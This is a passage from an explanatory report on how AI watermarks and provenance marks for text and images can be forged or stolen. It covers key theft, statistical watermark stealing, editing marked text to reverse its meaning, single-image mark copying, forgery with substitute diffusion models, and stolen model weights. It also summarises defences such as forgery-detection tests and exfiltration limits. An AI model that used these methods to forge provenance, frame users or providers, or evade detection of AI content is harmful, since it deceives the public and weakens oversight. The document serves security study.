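2. Use the stolen key to read the customer's number from it.
3. Write a threat or a piece of propaganda, and mark it with the same number.

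The provider's detector would then name the customer, and a stricter threshold would not help because the forger can make the mark as strong as necessary. (According to *Pin It on Anyone* (2026), someone can shift the blame to an innocent user even without the key.)

Giving each user a separate key limits the damage if a thief steals only one. But a detector that traces text to a user needs every key, so a thief who breaks into it can forge any user's watermark.

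Anthropic says that neither Claude's text watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a person, organisation or chat. Someone who stole the key could make a text look like Claude's work, but the mark would not point to a particular customer. For the same reason, Anthropic can't use the watermark to trace someone who misuses Claude.

### Why checking a watermark needs the secret

*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines the watermarked model and its detector as functions that take the same secret key. The detector needs the key because it has to work out which words were green at each position before it can count them. A forger needs the same information to choose green words.

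A signature is made with one key and checked with another, so Nikon could have published its cameras' public keys without helping a forger. But changing a single character invalidates a signature, while a watermark can survive a fair amount of editing. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) discusses proposed watermarks that anyone can check with a public key, but the watermarks in Gemini's and Claude's text use a shared secret.

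This becomes a problem when other organisations want to check content themselves. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested that social media platforms could run the detector, and Gowal and colleagues expect companies to run detection on most of what people share online, far more often than they mark content. Each platform that runs its own detector for a text watermark needs a copy of the key, and a thief will look for the least protected copy.

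Suppose each organisation with a copy of the key has a 1% chance of losing it each year, independently of the others. The yearly risk that at least one copy is lost is then 1% with one holder and about 18% (1 − 0.99^20) with 20. The 1% is only an illustration, and real organisations differ, but the risk always rises with the number of copies. If the copies are identical, nobody can tell from a forgery which organisation lost the key.

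A provider can avoid this by keeping the detector on its own servers, as Anthropic does. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* likewise tells people to check an image, video or audio clip by uploading it to Gemini, Search or Chrome. But *DHMark* (2026) points out that users then have to trust the service and may have to reveal the text to it. A newspaper might not want to send a confidential document to an AI company to find out whether an AI wrote it.

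Partners that add the watermark themselves also need a secret, or access to a system that holds it. Gowal and colleagues say that SynthID is least exposed when it stays inside Google, and that each step towards outside customers or public release gives attackers more information or access they can use. Partners such as OpenAI may use separate versions of the networks, and hidden messages can distinguish one customer's images from another's. But Gowal and colleagues warn that publishing one version could help attackers imitate similar versions that remain private. Stealing one version could help attackers in the same way.

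### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic has published the method behind its text watermark and says that anyone with the key can detect the pattern. Its explanation does not cover where the company keeps the key, who can use it, what would happen after a theft, or whether all Claude models share one key. Hugging Face advises using a separate configuration for each model, which would limit what a thief could forge with one stolen configuration. Desyatirikov lists the schedule for changing keys and the number of preceding tokens in the hash among the details that Anthropic has not disclosed.

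Google has published more about possible attacks. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarks like theirs are vulnerable to stealing and forgery. Gowal and colleagues list attackers who obtain private keys as a threat to image watermarks, and say that Google can tightly control access to secrets when it uses the system internally. But neither paper explains how Google stores or replaces the secrets it uses in its products.

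Some of this silence is sensible, since describing where a key is kept would help a thief. But a company could say, without helping a thief, how many keys it has, whether it replaces them regularly and whether it would announce a theft. eMudhra had to answer questions like these in public because browser makers could remove it from their trust lists.

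## Can a watermark be forged without stealing its key?

Guarding a watermark's key doesn't prevent forgery if outsiders can forge the watermark without it. Researchers have forged several text and image watermarks just by studying watermarked content, in one case with $42 worth of queries. Google's text watermark has resisted such attacks much better in research tests. No independent test seems to have settled the dispute over Google's image watermark.

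### Guessing the green words

The red-green watermark makes a model choose words from secret green lists more often. Anyone who collects enough of the model's text can look for words that are unusually common. Suppose "rapid" follows "the" twice in every 1,000 cases in ordinary writing, but four times in the marked text. "Rapid" is then probably green after "the". A forger who makes this comparison for many words gets a rough copy of the lists without learning the key.

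*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) turned this idea into an automatic attack. Its main target was Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The watermark was a version based on the three preceding words, which earlier researchers had thought safe from forgery. The attacker knew how the watermark worked but not its key, and could send prompts and read the answers. The attack used 30,000 prompts, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices. A different model, Mistral 7B, then wrote the forgeries, with a bonus for words that seemed to be green.

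Of the forgeries, 82% passed a detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in 1,000. A forgery counted as a failure if GPT-4 judged it badly written. When the attacker used only 1,000 prompts, about 40% still passed a detector set to wrongly flag one unmarked text in a million. The attacker pays for the prompts once and can then produce any number of texts.

The main difficulty is that most combinations of words are rare. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion combinations of three preceding words, and a forger will never see most of them. Jovanović and colleagues got around this by also counting shorter combinations, which occur more often and still give some information about the lists. Without this step, the success rate fell from about 80% to below 50%.

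The forged text can also contain things that the provider's model would refuse to write. Llama 2 refused all 100 harmful requests that the researchers chose, while Mistral refused only 4%. Mistral's answers carried the forged mark about as often as its harmless texts did, although the attacker had learned the mark from harmless text. In another test, the attacker used a program to paraphrase existing unmarked text and add the mark, and at least 74% of the results were good paraphrases that passed as watermarked. A forger might therefore be able to put an AI watermark on a paraphrase of a whistleblower's letter without a stolen key, though not on the original wording.

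Jovanović and colleagues knew of no company using a text watermark in a product at the time, so they saw no way for anyone to misuse the attack. Gemini, Claude and, in the EU, ChatGPT now mark their text.

### Newer attacks on text

A forger can train another model on the marked text instead of counting words. Models trained this way pick up some of the original's word preferences, including those the watermark caused. Researchers call this "radioactivity", and it can help a company notice that someone has trained a model on its output. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses it for forgery. The attacker trains a model on a trusted company's marked output, and that model then writes disinformation that carries the company's watermark. The same effect could presumably give a developer's model a faint trace of somebody else's watermark by accident.

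Training takes much more marked text than counting does. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) reproduced an earlier training attack with 640,000 marked passages, about seven times as much text as the counting attack used. The attack still couldn't reliably forge a watermark whose lists depended on the three preceding words.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, tested forgery under harder conditions. Their attacker had 10,000 marked texts, no access to a detector, and no knowledge of the watermark's settings, such as which of the preceding words affect the lists. The attack, called Adaptive Stealing, prepares several guesses about those settings and picks the most promising one for each new word. They targeted two fairly small open models with three watermarks, including a research version of Google's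 SynthID-Text. The forgeries were 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 words.

| Watermark | Genuine marked text detected | Forgeries that passed, 2024 attack | Forgeries that passed, Adaptive Stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 100% | 6–19% | 36–48% |
| "Unbiased" watermark | 97–100% | 5–9% | 18–20% |
| SynthID-Text, research version | 100% | 2–4% | 4–13% |

The detectors were set so that 1% of unmarked text would pass as watermarked by chance. Adaptive Stealing clearly beat the older attack, but it still failed at least 87% of the time against SynthID-Text. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that it causes "relatively large damage to text quality".

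The 2024 attack by Jovanović and colleagues did far worse in Zhang's test than in their own. The smaller sample probably isn't the main reason, since Jovanović and colleagues found little change in their results beyond about 10,000 prompts. But Zhang's attacker lacked the watermark settings that the original attacker knew. The watermarks and models also differed, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

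In another of Zhang's experiments, the lists depended only on the previous word. When the attacker guessed this correctly, the detector scored a forgery above an unmarked text 99.7% of the time. When the lists depended on four preceding words, this fell to about 61%, compared with 50% by chance. SynthID-Text also uses the last four tokens, which may partly explain its resistance. However, the attacker's guesses covered only three preceding words, so an attack designed for four might do better. Looking further back also makes the mark easier to remove, because each edit disturbs more of it.

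### How a detector helps the forger

A forger whose texts pass only 10% of the time can use a detector to find the ones that do. If each draft has an independent 10% chance, checking 20 drafts gives an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one that passes. Even with ordinary unmarked text, 20 drafts would have an 18% chance of including one that passes if the detector wrongly flags 1% of such text as watermarked. A real detector should therefore use a much stricter threshold than the one in Zhang's tests.

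Jovanović and colleagues measured this advantage with five drafts per prompt. Using the detector and a quality score to choose the best draft raised the attacker's success rate from 82% to 99%, and from 54% to 91% on a version of the watermark that was harder to forge. An attacker who chose among the drafts without the detector reached only 59% on the harder version.

Limiting the number of queries would do little to stop this, since five or 20 checks look like normal use. Restricting who can use the detector is more effective, as Anthropic does for Claude's text and the EU's Code of Practice allows for plain text.

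Image detectors are more open. Anyone can upload a picture to Gemini, which combines the watermark check with its own reasoning, according to Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. A forger probably learns less from Gemini's answer than from an exact score. Google fully released its image and video detector on 7 October 2026, according to Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*.

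Google has good reasons to do this, because a watermark is of little use if nobody can check it. In 2026 a fake image of the US senator Mitch McConnell circulated while he was out of public view after going to hospital. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported that people had shared the image as screenshots, but the watermark survived and could be used to identify it as fake. As such cases lead journalists to trust the watermark, it becomes more useful to anyone who can add it to a real photograph to make the photograph look fake.

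### Changing a few words

The simplest forgery is to edit a genuine marked text, which requires no statistics and no detector. For example, a forger can reverse a text's advice by changing "this medicine is safe during pregnancy" to "this medicine is unsafe during pregnancy". The detector still finds the mark because nearly all the words are still the model's.

In the earlier red-green example, five replacements would lower the *z* of an average marked text from 8.4 to 7.0 at worst, still far above the threshold of 4. The forger needs only one genuine text, and the replacements don't make the writing worse.

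Gloaguen and colleagues call this "piggyback" spoofing and point out that it exploits the watermark's robustness. A provider wants the mark to survive light editing, because otherwise anyone could remove it by changing a few words. But the detector can't distinguish an edit that corrects a typo from one that reverses a medical recommendation.

The forger needs a genuine text close to the desired one, but can often get it easily by first asking the model for a harmless version. A provider that logs its output could find the original and show what changed, but the Code of Practice makes such logging optional.

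### Copying a mark from a single image

Most earlier attempts to forge image watermarks needed many watermarked images. If a system adds nearly the same pattern to every image, a forger can average a hundred of them, which blurs their contents together and leaves the pattern. Averaging fails if the pattern changes with the image or if each image carries a different hidden message.

In October 2025 researchers from Meta and ETH Zurich showed that one image can be enough. Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, trained a neural network to prefer clean photographs to copies with faint artificial waves, lines and noise. It never saw a real watermark during training. To extract a mark, a program adjusts the marked image until the network considers it clean. The difference between the two versions is an estimate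 of the watermark, which the forger can add to any other picture:

forged image = new image + (marked image − cleaned image)

Souček and colleagues tested this attack on 100 images for each of four watermarking systems, all of which hide a message in the picture as a string of bits. The attacker had no detector and didn't know which system had made the watermark. The researchers measured what percentage of the bits the detector read correctly from the forgeries, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

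| Watermark | Average of 100 marked images | One marked image |
|---|---|---|
| CIN | 100% | 100% |
| MBRS | 91% | 83% |
| Video Seal | 59% | 83% |
| TrustMark | 61% | 61% |

These figures measure the share of bits that are correct. Whether a forgery passes depends on how many wrong bits the detector tolerates. MBRS hides 256 bits, so 83% means about 212 are correct. An unmarked image would match about 128, give or take 8, so a match of 212 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A detector that checks only whether the mark is present would probably accept the forgery, but one that requires the exact message, for example to identify a user, might not.

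The forgeries differed from the clean pictures by roughly 7 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, a smaller change than averaging made, but the method sometimes blurred fine textures such as the surface of water. Training the network took 60 hours on eight graphics processors, but it didn't need retraining for each new watermark.

TrustMark resisted both attacks. Souček and colleagues think this is because both its detector and the program that adds the mark depend heavily on the picture. Video Seal also fits its mark to each picture, but its detector largely ignores the picture and accepts a mark from a different one. Souček and colleagues recommend training detectors to reject marks transplanted from other pictures. They did not test SynthID.

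### Forging with a substitute model

The attack on single images doesn't work on "semantic" watermarks, which affect what a picture shows and not just its fine detail. Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. A semantic watermark hides a pattern in the starting noise. To check a picture, the provider runs the steps backwards to approximate the starting noise, then looks for the pattern.

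A forger can do the same with a different, freely available model. The forger recovers the noise from one marked image, then slightly alters an ordinary photograph until running the steps backwards from the photograph gives similar noise. The provider's detector may then find the pattern in a photograph the provider's model never produced.

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works. The substitute model was always Stable Diffusion 2.1, while the provider used one of five models. Four of the six watermarks hide a pattern in the frequencies of the noise, and the other two encode a string of bits in it. The table gives the share of 100 forged photographs that passed after the longest attack.

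| Provider's model | Four frequency watermarks | Two bit-string watermarks |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, same as the substitute | 100% | 100% |
| SDXL | 55–100% | 99–100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 14–85% | 97–99% |
| FLUX.1 | 0–14% | 79–88% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0–63% | 89–94% |

The attack works almost perfectly when the forger's model matches the service's. Lee and colleagues consider this case less representative of real threats, but a forger can get a matching model whenever the service runs a public one. A thief with a private model's weights would also have a matching model.

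When the models differ, the forger recovers the noise less accurately. Lee and colleagues show mathematically that some of this error remains however much computing the forger uses, but a detector that tolerates enough damage will still accept the forgery. The error protected most of the frequency watermarks on the two newest models, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. It did not protect the bit-string watermarks, even though their detectors were set to flag only one unmarked image in a million, against one in 1,000 for the others. On FLUX.1, the forgery success rate for one of the two bit-string watermarks rose from 0% after 20 steps of the attack to 88% after 100.

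The error can also expose the forgery. Lee and colleagues compared the noise recovered from each image with the noise the provider originally used. One of their measures ranked forgeries as more suspicious than genuine images practically every time when the models differed, and at least 96% of the time when they matched. Heavy noise and some other kinds of damage make genuine images harder to tell from forgeries, so a provider using this test might sometimes reject its own images.

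### Has anyone forged SynthID's image watermark?

Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, reported for The Verge that a software developer called Aloshdenny claimed in April 2026 to have reverse-engineered SynthID's watermark for images. Aloshdenny had asked Gemini for 200 completely black or white images. A black image has no content, so any pixel that isn't black should be part of the watermark. Averaging the images brought out a pattern. Aloshdenny said a program could partly remove this pattern from other pictures or insert it into them.

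Aloshdenny acknowledged, though, that the tool couldn't delete the watermark and only kept the detector from recognizing it, and described SynthID as "genuinely good engineering". Google's spokesperson told The Verge that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", but that statement doesn't address whether the tool can insert one. Weatherbed had not tried the tool and doubted that it would let unskilled people remove or insert watermarks.

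There are reasons to doubt the forgery claim in particular. Gowal and colleagues trained SynthID to fit its mark to each image, so a pattern taken from black images may not work on a photograph. In Souček's tests, averaging worked very well on marks that hardly changed between images and poorly on marks that varied more. But some systems with varying marks still accepted marks copied from other images, and only tests with Google's detector can show whether SynthID does too.

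The independent evidence so far concerns removal. *MarkNull* (August 2026) tested several attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3 and used the Gemini app to check whether the SynthID watermark was still there. The watermark survived one of the simpler attacks but failed badly against the more advanced ones. The sample is small, and erasing a mark is a different task from forging one. An attacker can erase a mark by damaging it in almost any way, but a forger has to produce something that the detector accepts.

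A forger would have plenty of material to study. Google said in spring 2026 that people had made more than 100 billion images and videos with its tools, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). No independent test of forging SynthID's image watermark seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so both Aloshdenny's claim and the watermark's resistance to forgery remain unproven.

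### How a provider can recognise a learned forgery

A forged text can pass the detector and still differ from genuine output. A forger who has learned from samples knows which words are green after the phrases in those samples, but has to guess after rare phrases. The forger's green words therefore tend to follow common phrases, while the provider's system favours green words after both rare and common ones.

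Gloaguen and colleagues built a test on this difference. For each word in a suspicious text, the provider notes whether it is green and how common the surrounding phrase is in ordinary writing. The test then computes the correlation between the two, *S*. Genuine text can also show some correlation, because a very common phrase often has only one natural next word and the watermark can't change it. To allow for this, the provider gives its own model the opening of the suspicious text, has it write a new continuation, and compares the two correlations. In its basic form the test is

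*Z* = (*S*₁ − *S*₂) / √(1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂)

where *S*₁ and *T*₁ are the correlation and length of the suspicious text, and *S*₂ and *T*₂ are those of the new one. Length matters a great deal. If both texts have 500 tokens, the correlations must differ by about 0.16 before the provider can call the text a forgery with a 1% risk of a false alarm. With 3,000 tokens, a difference of about 0.07 is enough.

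Gloaguen and colleagues tried the test on forgeries from the 2024 counting attack and the earlier training attack. All the forgeries had passed the ordinary watermark detector. The ranges cover both attacks and several watermark settings.

| Length of suspicious text | Forgeries recognised at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 16–62% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37–93% |
| 2,000 tokens | 73–100% |
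| 3,000 tokens | 91–100% |

Three thousand tokens is more than 2,000 words, far longer than most social media posts or emails. The provider can join several texts to reach this length, but only if it knows they come from the same source.

The test could also miss some forgeries. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who adapts while learning the lists might avoid leaving these traces. Despite its name, Adaptive Stealing may not be such an attack, because it still learns from a fixed collection of samples. Human editing of genuine marked text did not raise the false alarm rate. This helps honest users, but it suggests that the test would also miss a forger who changed only a few words of genuine text to reverse its meaning.

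The test also would not reliably catch a thief who has the real key. With the key, the thief can work out the green list after any phrase, even one that nobody has written before, so the thief never has to guess and need not leave the pattern that the test looks for. Gloaguen and colleagues assume that the key has not leaked, because forgeries would otherwise be hard to distinguish from genuine text.

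A stolen key is therefore most useful to someone who wants to publish a lot of forged text from one source. With that much text, the test would expose a forger who had only learned the watermark from samples, but it would often miss such a forgery in a single short message.

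## What do stolen model weights let an attacker forge?

Model weights and watermark keys are separate secrets, so someone who steals the weights can't necessarily forge the developer's watermark. Whether they can depends on where the developer adds the watermark.

| Where the mark is made | What a stolen copy produces | What else the thief needs to forge the mark |
|---|---|---|
| In the software that runs the model, as with most text watermarks | Unmarked output | The watermark key |
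| In the weights | Marked output | Nothing |
| In the random noise from which an image starts | Unmarked output | One marked image, or the watermark key |
| In a signature that the developer's server adds | Unsigned output | The signing key, or a way to use it |

### Marks that the serving software adds

Most text watermarks are added by separate software that picks each next word using the model's likelihoods. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, call this "decoding-based" watermarking and point out that anyone who holds the weights can use ordinary software to pick the words instead, producing text with no watermark. Image watermarks that a program adds to finished pictures are just as easy to avoid. *The Stable Signature* reports that users could switch off the watermark in the original public release of the image generator Stable Diffusion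 by disabling a single line of code.

Someone who stole the weights of a model marked in this way could therefore produce propaganda or fraudulent messages that the developer's detector would miss. The thief's output would be harder to trace, which is a serious loss for the developer, but this does not help the thief frame anyone.

The weights may still help a forger indirectly. The counting attack on the red-green watermark looks for words that are more common in marked text than in ordinary writing. A forger with the weights could instead compare the marked text with the model's exact likelihoods before watermarking, which are a much better baseline. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports a similar advantage for detectors. On Wikipedia-style text, counting green words found about 91% of marked passages, while comparing likelihoods with and without the watermark found about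 99%. The detector knew the watermark, which a forger would still have to learn, so the experiment only suggests that forgers would benefit too.

### An image model that marks everything it makes

Developers who publish their weights or give copies to customers want a watermark that people can't simply switch off. *The Stable Signature*, a method from Meta and the French research institute Inria, builds the watermark into the image generator itself.

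The generators it works with create a picture in a compressed form. A part of the model called the decoder then turns this into pixels. The researchers first train a separate network, the extractor, to read 48 hidden bits from a picture. They then adjust the decoder's weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

*L* = *L*ₘ + *λL*ᵢ

*L*ₘ is large when the extractor reads the wrong bits, *L*ᵢ is large when the picture looks different from the original decoder's version, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. Training took one minute on one graphics processor and used fewer than 500 images. Afterwards, every picture the decoder produces contains the chosen 48 bits, whatever software runs the decoder.

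To check a picture, the developer counts how many of the 48 bits match. An unmarked picture should match about 24 by chance, and fewer than one in a million would match 41 or more. Unedited pictures from the marked generator match about 99% of the bits on average.

These odds are good evidence that the picture came from the marked decoder, but they don't show who ran it. *The Stable Signature* proposes that a developer give each customer a copy with a different set of bits, so that the developer can trace misuse to the customer responsible. If someone steals a customer's copy, every picture the thief makes with it will be traced to that customer. The extractor will read the bits correctly, and the customer will have to prove that somebody else had the file.

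The thief could probably mark genuine photographs too. During training, the researchers feed ordinary photographs through the model's encoder, which compresses them, and then through the marked decoder, which rebuilds them with the hidden bits. Someone with both parts can do the same with a news photograph, which would produce a close copy that passes as AI-generated.

Two customers who want to avoid being traced can average the weights of their copies. The researchers found that the bits on which the two copies agree survive, while the others come out at random. Two random sets of 48 bits agree on about 24, and about half of the other 24 should match either customer by chance. The averaged model should therefore match each customer on about 36 bits, which is usually too few to identify anyone. It is also unlikely to implicate a third customer, whose bits should match on only about 24.

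A thief who prefers to avoid attribution can also remove the mark by training the decoder further. When the method's inventors tried this, the pictures deteriorated before the mark was gone. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained the decoder so that more than 94% of the model's pictures escaped detection and still looked good, though they tested only 100 pictures per model. The training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor with the model's encoder and about six days without it.

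### Text models with the mark in their weights

Gu and colleagues showed that a language model can learn a watermark from another model. They trained a "student" model to match a "teacher" model's next-word probabilities after watermarking software had adjusted them. The student then produced watermarked text with ordinary software and no key. For the stronger watermarks they tried, text without a watermark would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of looking as strongly marked as the student's typical passage.

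A thief who copies such a student also gets the developer's watermark. The thief can't check for the mark without the key, but the developer's detector will probably flag every long passage the model writes. Gu and colleagues concluded that people should use watermarks to detect AI text in general, not to attribute it to a particular model.

OpenStamp needs much less training because it changes only the model's last layer. At each step, the earlier layers produce a list of numbers, *h*, that summarises the text so far. The last layer multiplies *h* by a large table of weights, *U*, to get a score for every possible next word. Bakshi and colleagues add a second table, *W*:

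scores = (*U* + *W*)*h* = *Uh* + *Wh*

*Wh* is the watermark. It gives a bonus to the words on one of several green lists, and *W* is designed so that passages with similar meanings lead to the same list, which helps the watermark survive paraphrasing.

The developer publishes *U* + *W* and keeps the original *U* private. Anyone who steals *U* can subtract it from the published table to obtain *W*. With *W*, the thief can run the detector, remove the watermark and presumably also strengthen it. The unmarked weights therefore serve as a watermark key, so the method can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

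Anyone who downloads the published model can generate watermarked text with it, even without *U*. Bakshi and colleagues intended this, because the watermark is meant to show which model wrote a text. The watermark can't identify the user who generated the text.

Their detector also makes accusations harder to defend. It compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the original one, and the typical result for unmarked text depends on its source. Unlike a count of green words, this comparison has no single false alarm rate that applies to everyone's writing.

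### How long the mark survives

People who obtain a model often change it, and some changes accidentally weaken the mark. Bakshi and colleagues tested four watermarking methods on Meta's Llama 2: OpenStamp; a student model trained on the red-green watermark; Unremovable, which always favours the same words; and GaussMark, which adds random noise to some of the weights. The table gives the share of marked passages that a detector found when it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked ones.

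| Method | Original model | Weights stored with less precision | After training on instructions: news text | After training on instructions: answers to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 99% | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| Red-green student | 99% | 99% | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 85% | 84% | 78% | 30% |

Storing weights with less precision, which lets large models run on cheaper computers, made almost no difference here, but it does more damage to some other marks. With the method in *MarkTune* (2025), detection fell from 96% to 75% after this change, to 84% after removing some of the weights, and to 58% after averaging the weights with another model's.

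Training on instructions turns a raw language model into a chatbot, so the last column probably matters most. A thief who trained the red-green student this way would lose most of the mark from its answers without trying to.

Researchers have made the watermarks somewhat more durable. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) describes a student model whose watermark better survives averaging with other models, with no loss of performance before the averaging. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that training on far more watermarked text helped a small model keep its watermark. But long further training still often made the watermark ineffective, and the approach would be expensive for large models.

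All this limits what a developer can learn from a stolen model's output. It does little to stop a thief from framing the developer, because a thief with that aim has no reason to change the weights.

### Copies made without the weight files

A match can mislead even when nobody stole any weights. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based companies had copied abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies used distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale and training another model on them. The new model imitates the original but has different weights.

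The imitation can also inherit the original's watermark, an effect known as radioactivity. *TextSeal* (2026) tested three text watermarks, including a version of SynthID-Text, by training student models on a watermarked teacher's step-by-step solutions. All three watermarks left a clear trace in the students. The students also improved by 10 to 15 percentage points on school maths problems, and watermarking did not make the solutions noticeably less useful for training.

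The trace is hard to remove completely. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), a model trained partly on watermarked text showed a pattern that would occur by chance about once in 10^15 cases, or about once in 10^8 after a second round of training on human writing. But tests for this trace examine the suspect model, often using a lot of text, and a faint trace in a model doesn't mean that each of its messages would trigger the original company's detector. Any message that did would be wrongly attributed to that company.

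### Image marks hidden in the starting noise

Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading are semantic watermarks, which mark the noise an image generator starts from. Tree-Ring hides circular patterns in the noise's frequencies. Gaussian Shading encrypts a string of bits and uses the result to choose noise that looks as random as ordinary noise. Neither mark is in the weights, so a stolen generator that starts from ordinary noise makes unmarked pictures.

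Stolen weights help a thief copy the watermark from somebody else's picture, because the thief can recover the noise that carries it without a substitute model. Besides altering existing photographs, the thief can use that noise to generate a new picture from a different prompt.

Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy a forger of Tree-Ring watermarks loses by using a substitute. The table gives the average squared error in the recovered noise, where 0 means perfect recovery and about 2 is the error expected between two unrelated sets of random noise.

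| Provider's model | Provider checking its own picture | Forger with the same model | Forger with the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.29 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.57 | 1.01 | 1.50 |

Even the provider can't exactly recover the noise it started from, because running the generation process backwards doesn't perfectly undo it. A forger with the same model still gets much closer than one with a substitute, and needs fewer steps. When Lee and colleagues altered photographs using the provider's own model, between 67% and 100% of the forgeries passed after 20 steps, depending on the watermark. With a substitute for Stable Diffusion 3, between 0% and 28% passed.

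Stolen weights make the most difference against watermarks that otherwise resist forgery well. One newer design chooses the noise with an error-correcting code, so an outsider can't tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. It resisted forgery with substitute models much better, but Lee and colleagues found forgery could still succeed when the forger's model was identical to the provider's.

The true weights also make forgeries harder to expose. Lee and colleagues also tested their forgery check on new pictures made from copied noise. When the attacker's model matched the provider's, the check's main measure ranked a forgery as more suspicious than a genuine picture 92% to 98% of the time. A second measure, which looks at small regions of the noise, did so only 80% of the time in the worst case. These error rates are too high for a provider that checks millions of genuine pictures.

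### Style and behaviour

People also try to recognise a model without any deliberate mark, using the phrases it often produces, its typical mistakes or its answers to particular questions. For images, this was already unreliable in 2023. *The Stable Signature* cites a leading method of the time that detected half of AI-generated pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of real ones. At that rate, a platform receiving a billion real pictures a day would have wrongly flagged 10 million.

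Better methods would not solve the problem of a stolen copy, because the copy really does behave like the original. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a threatening message came from a company's service or from a thief running the same weights. The useful number is the ratio

P(message | company's service) / P(message | thief's copy)

If the company and the attacker use the same weights, instructions and settings, they are equally likely to produce any given message, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A longer message or a more accurate test of style doesn't help. The investigator can correctly conclude that the company's model wrote the message and still blame the wrong party.

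A watermark added by the serving software can sometimes help distinguish a stolen copy's output from the company's own. A long passage from the company's service should carry the mark, so an unmarked passage in the same style might come from a stolen copy, but it might also be a paraphrase of genuine output. A thief who also has the watermark key can add the mark, and the company would then need other evidence, such as its logs.

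The thief can also train the stolen copy to produce text that the original would refuse to write, while keeping most of the original's style. An expert who compared this text with output from the company's public service would find a strong resemblance and might conclude that the company's safeguards had failed.

### False claims to own a model

The same evidence comes up in disputes about who made a model. A developer who suspects that a competitor stole its weights can look for its own watermark in the competitor's output, or ask the competitor's model secret test questions that only the developer's model should answer in a certain way. A dishonest claimant can abuse these tests in several ways.

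The simplest forgery is to sign the stolen file. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif defines a "model weight signature" as a digital signature on the hash of the weights. The signature shows that whoever holds the signing key vouches for exactly those weights, but not who trained them, because a thief can compute the same hash and sign it with a different key. If the thief changes even one weight, the developer's signature will no longer match the copy.

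A thief can also add a second watermark to a stolen generator, which takes a minute of training with Stable Signature, and could then claim that the real developer copied the model. A trusted timestamp on each side's weights might show who had them first, but only if the developer obtained one before the theft.

A claimant may not need a stolen model. The Stable Signature paper reports that its extractor, before correction, tended to read similar bits from ordinary pictures. Someone who declared that common pattern to be their signature could "find" it in pictures from a generator they had never used or had access to. Stable Signature corrects the bias and chooses signatures at random. A court or an online platform would have to check that a claimant had done the same, and had settled on both the extractor and the signature before seeing the disputed model.

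Sharif's draft also proposes a signed record that covers the hash of every training document. A thief with only the weights would not have those documents but could invent a different list, and proving that the model was not trained on the documents on it would be difficult and expensive.

### Why the weights can't forge a signed answer

Sharif's main proposal, which is one person's draft and not an adopted standard, is for a server to sign each answer a model gives, using a key that is separate from the weights. A thief could use stolen weights to produce answers but not valid signatures, because the weights contain no information about the key. For the same reason, stolen weights would not let a thief forge the Content Credentials that OpenAI attaches to its images.

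This protection works only when people expect a signature. Most people share chatbot answers as copied text or screenshots, so a missing signature would hardly make a forgery look suspicious.

An attacker might also get the real server to sign misleading text without stealing anything. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence and it does, the server would sign words the user chose. The signature would be genuine, but readers might mistake the sentence for the model's own view. Signing the request together with the answer would expose this trick, as long as readers saw both.

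### Can one break-in take both?

A thief who obtains the weights and the watermark key can produce text that matches the company's output in both style and watermark. Whether the thief could take both in one break-in depends on how the company runs its models.

The machine that applies the key for a text watermark usually works closely with the processors that hold the model weights, so an intruder who fully controlled it could probably read both the key and the weights. Companies can more easily keep other marks separate from the weights. They can watermark an image on a different machine after generating it, and keep signing keys in a hardware security module. But an intruder who controls the serving system may still be able to get content of their choice signed without extracting the key.

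Model weights take far longer to smuggle out than a watermark key because they are much larger. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using this size to its advantage by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Suppose an intruder can send out 10 million bits per second without being noticed. One terabyte of weights would take more than nine days, while a watermark key of 30 numbers, at 64 bits each, would take less than a millisecond. Such limits can give a company time to stop the theft of its weights, but they don't protect its keys.

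### What is known about weight security

The think tank RAND published a widely used scale of five security levels in 2024, from protection against amateurs (level 1) to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and company insiders, and level 4 the ordinary operations of leading state hackers.

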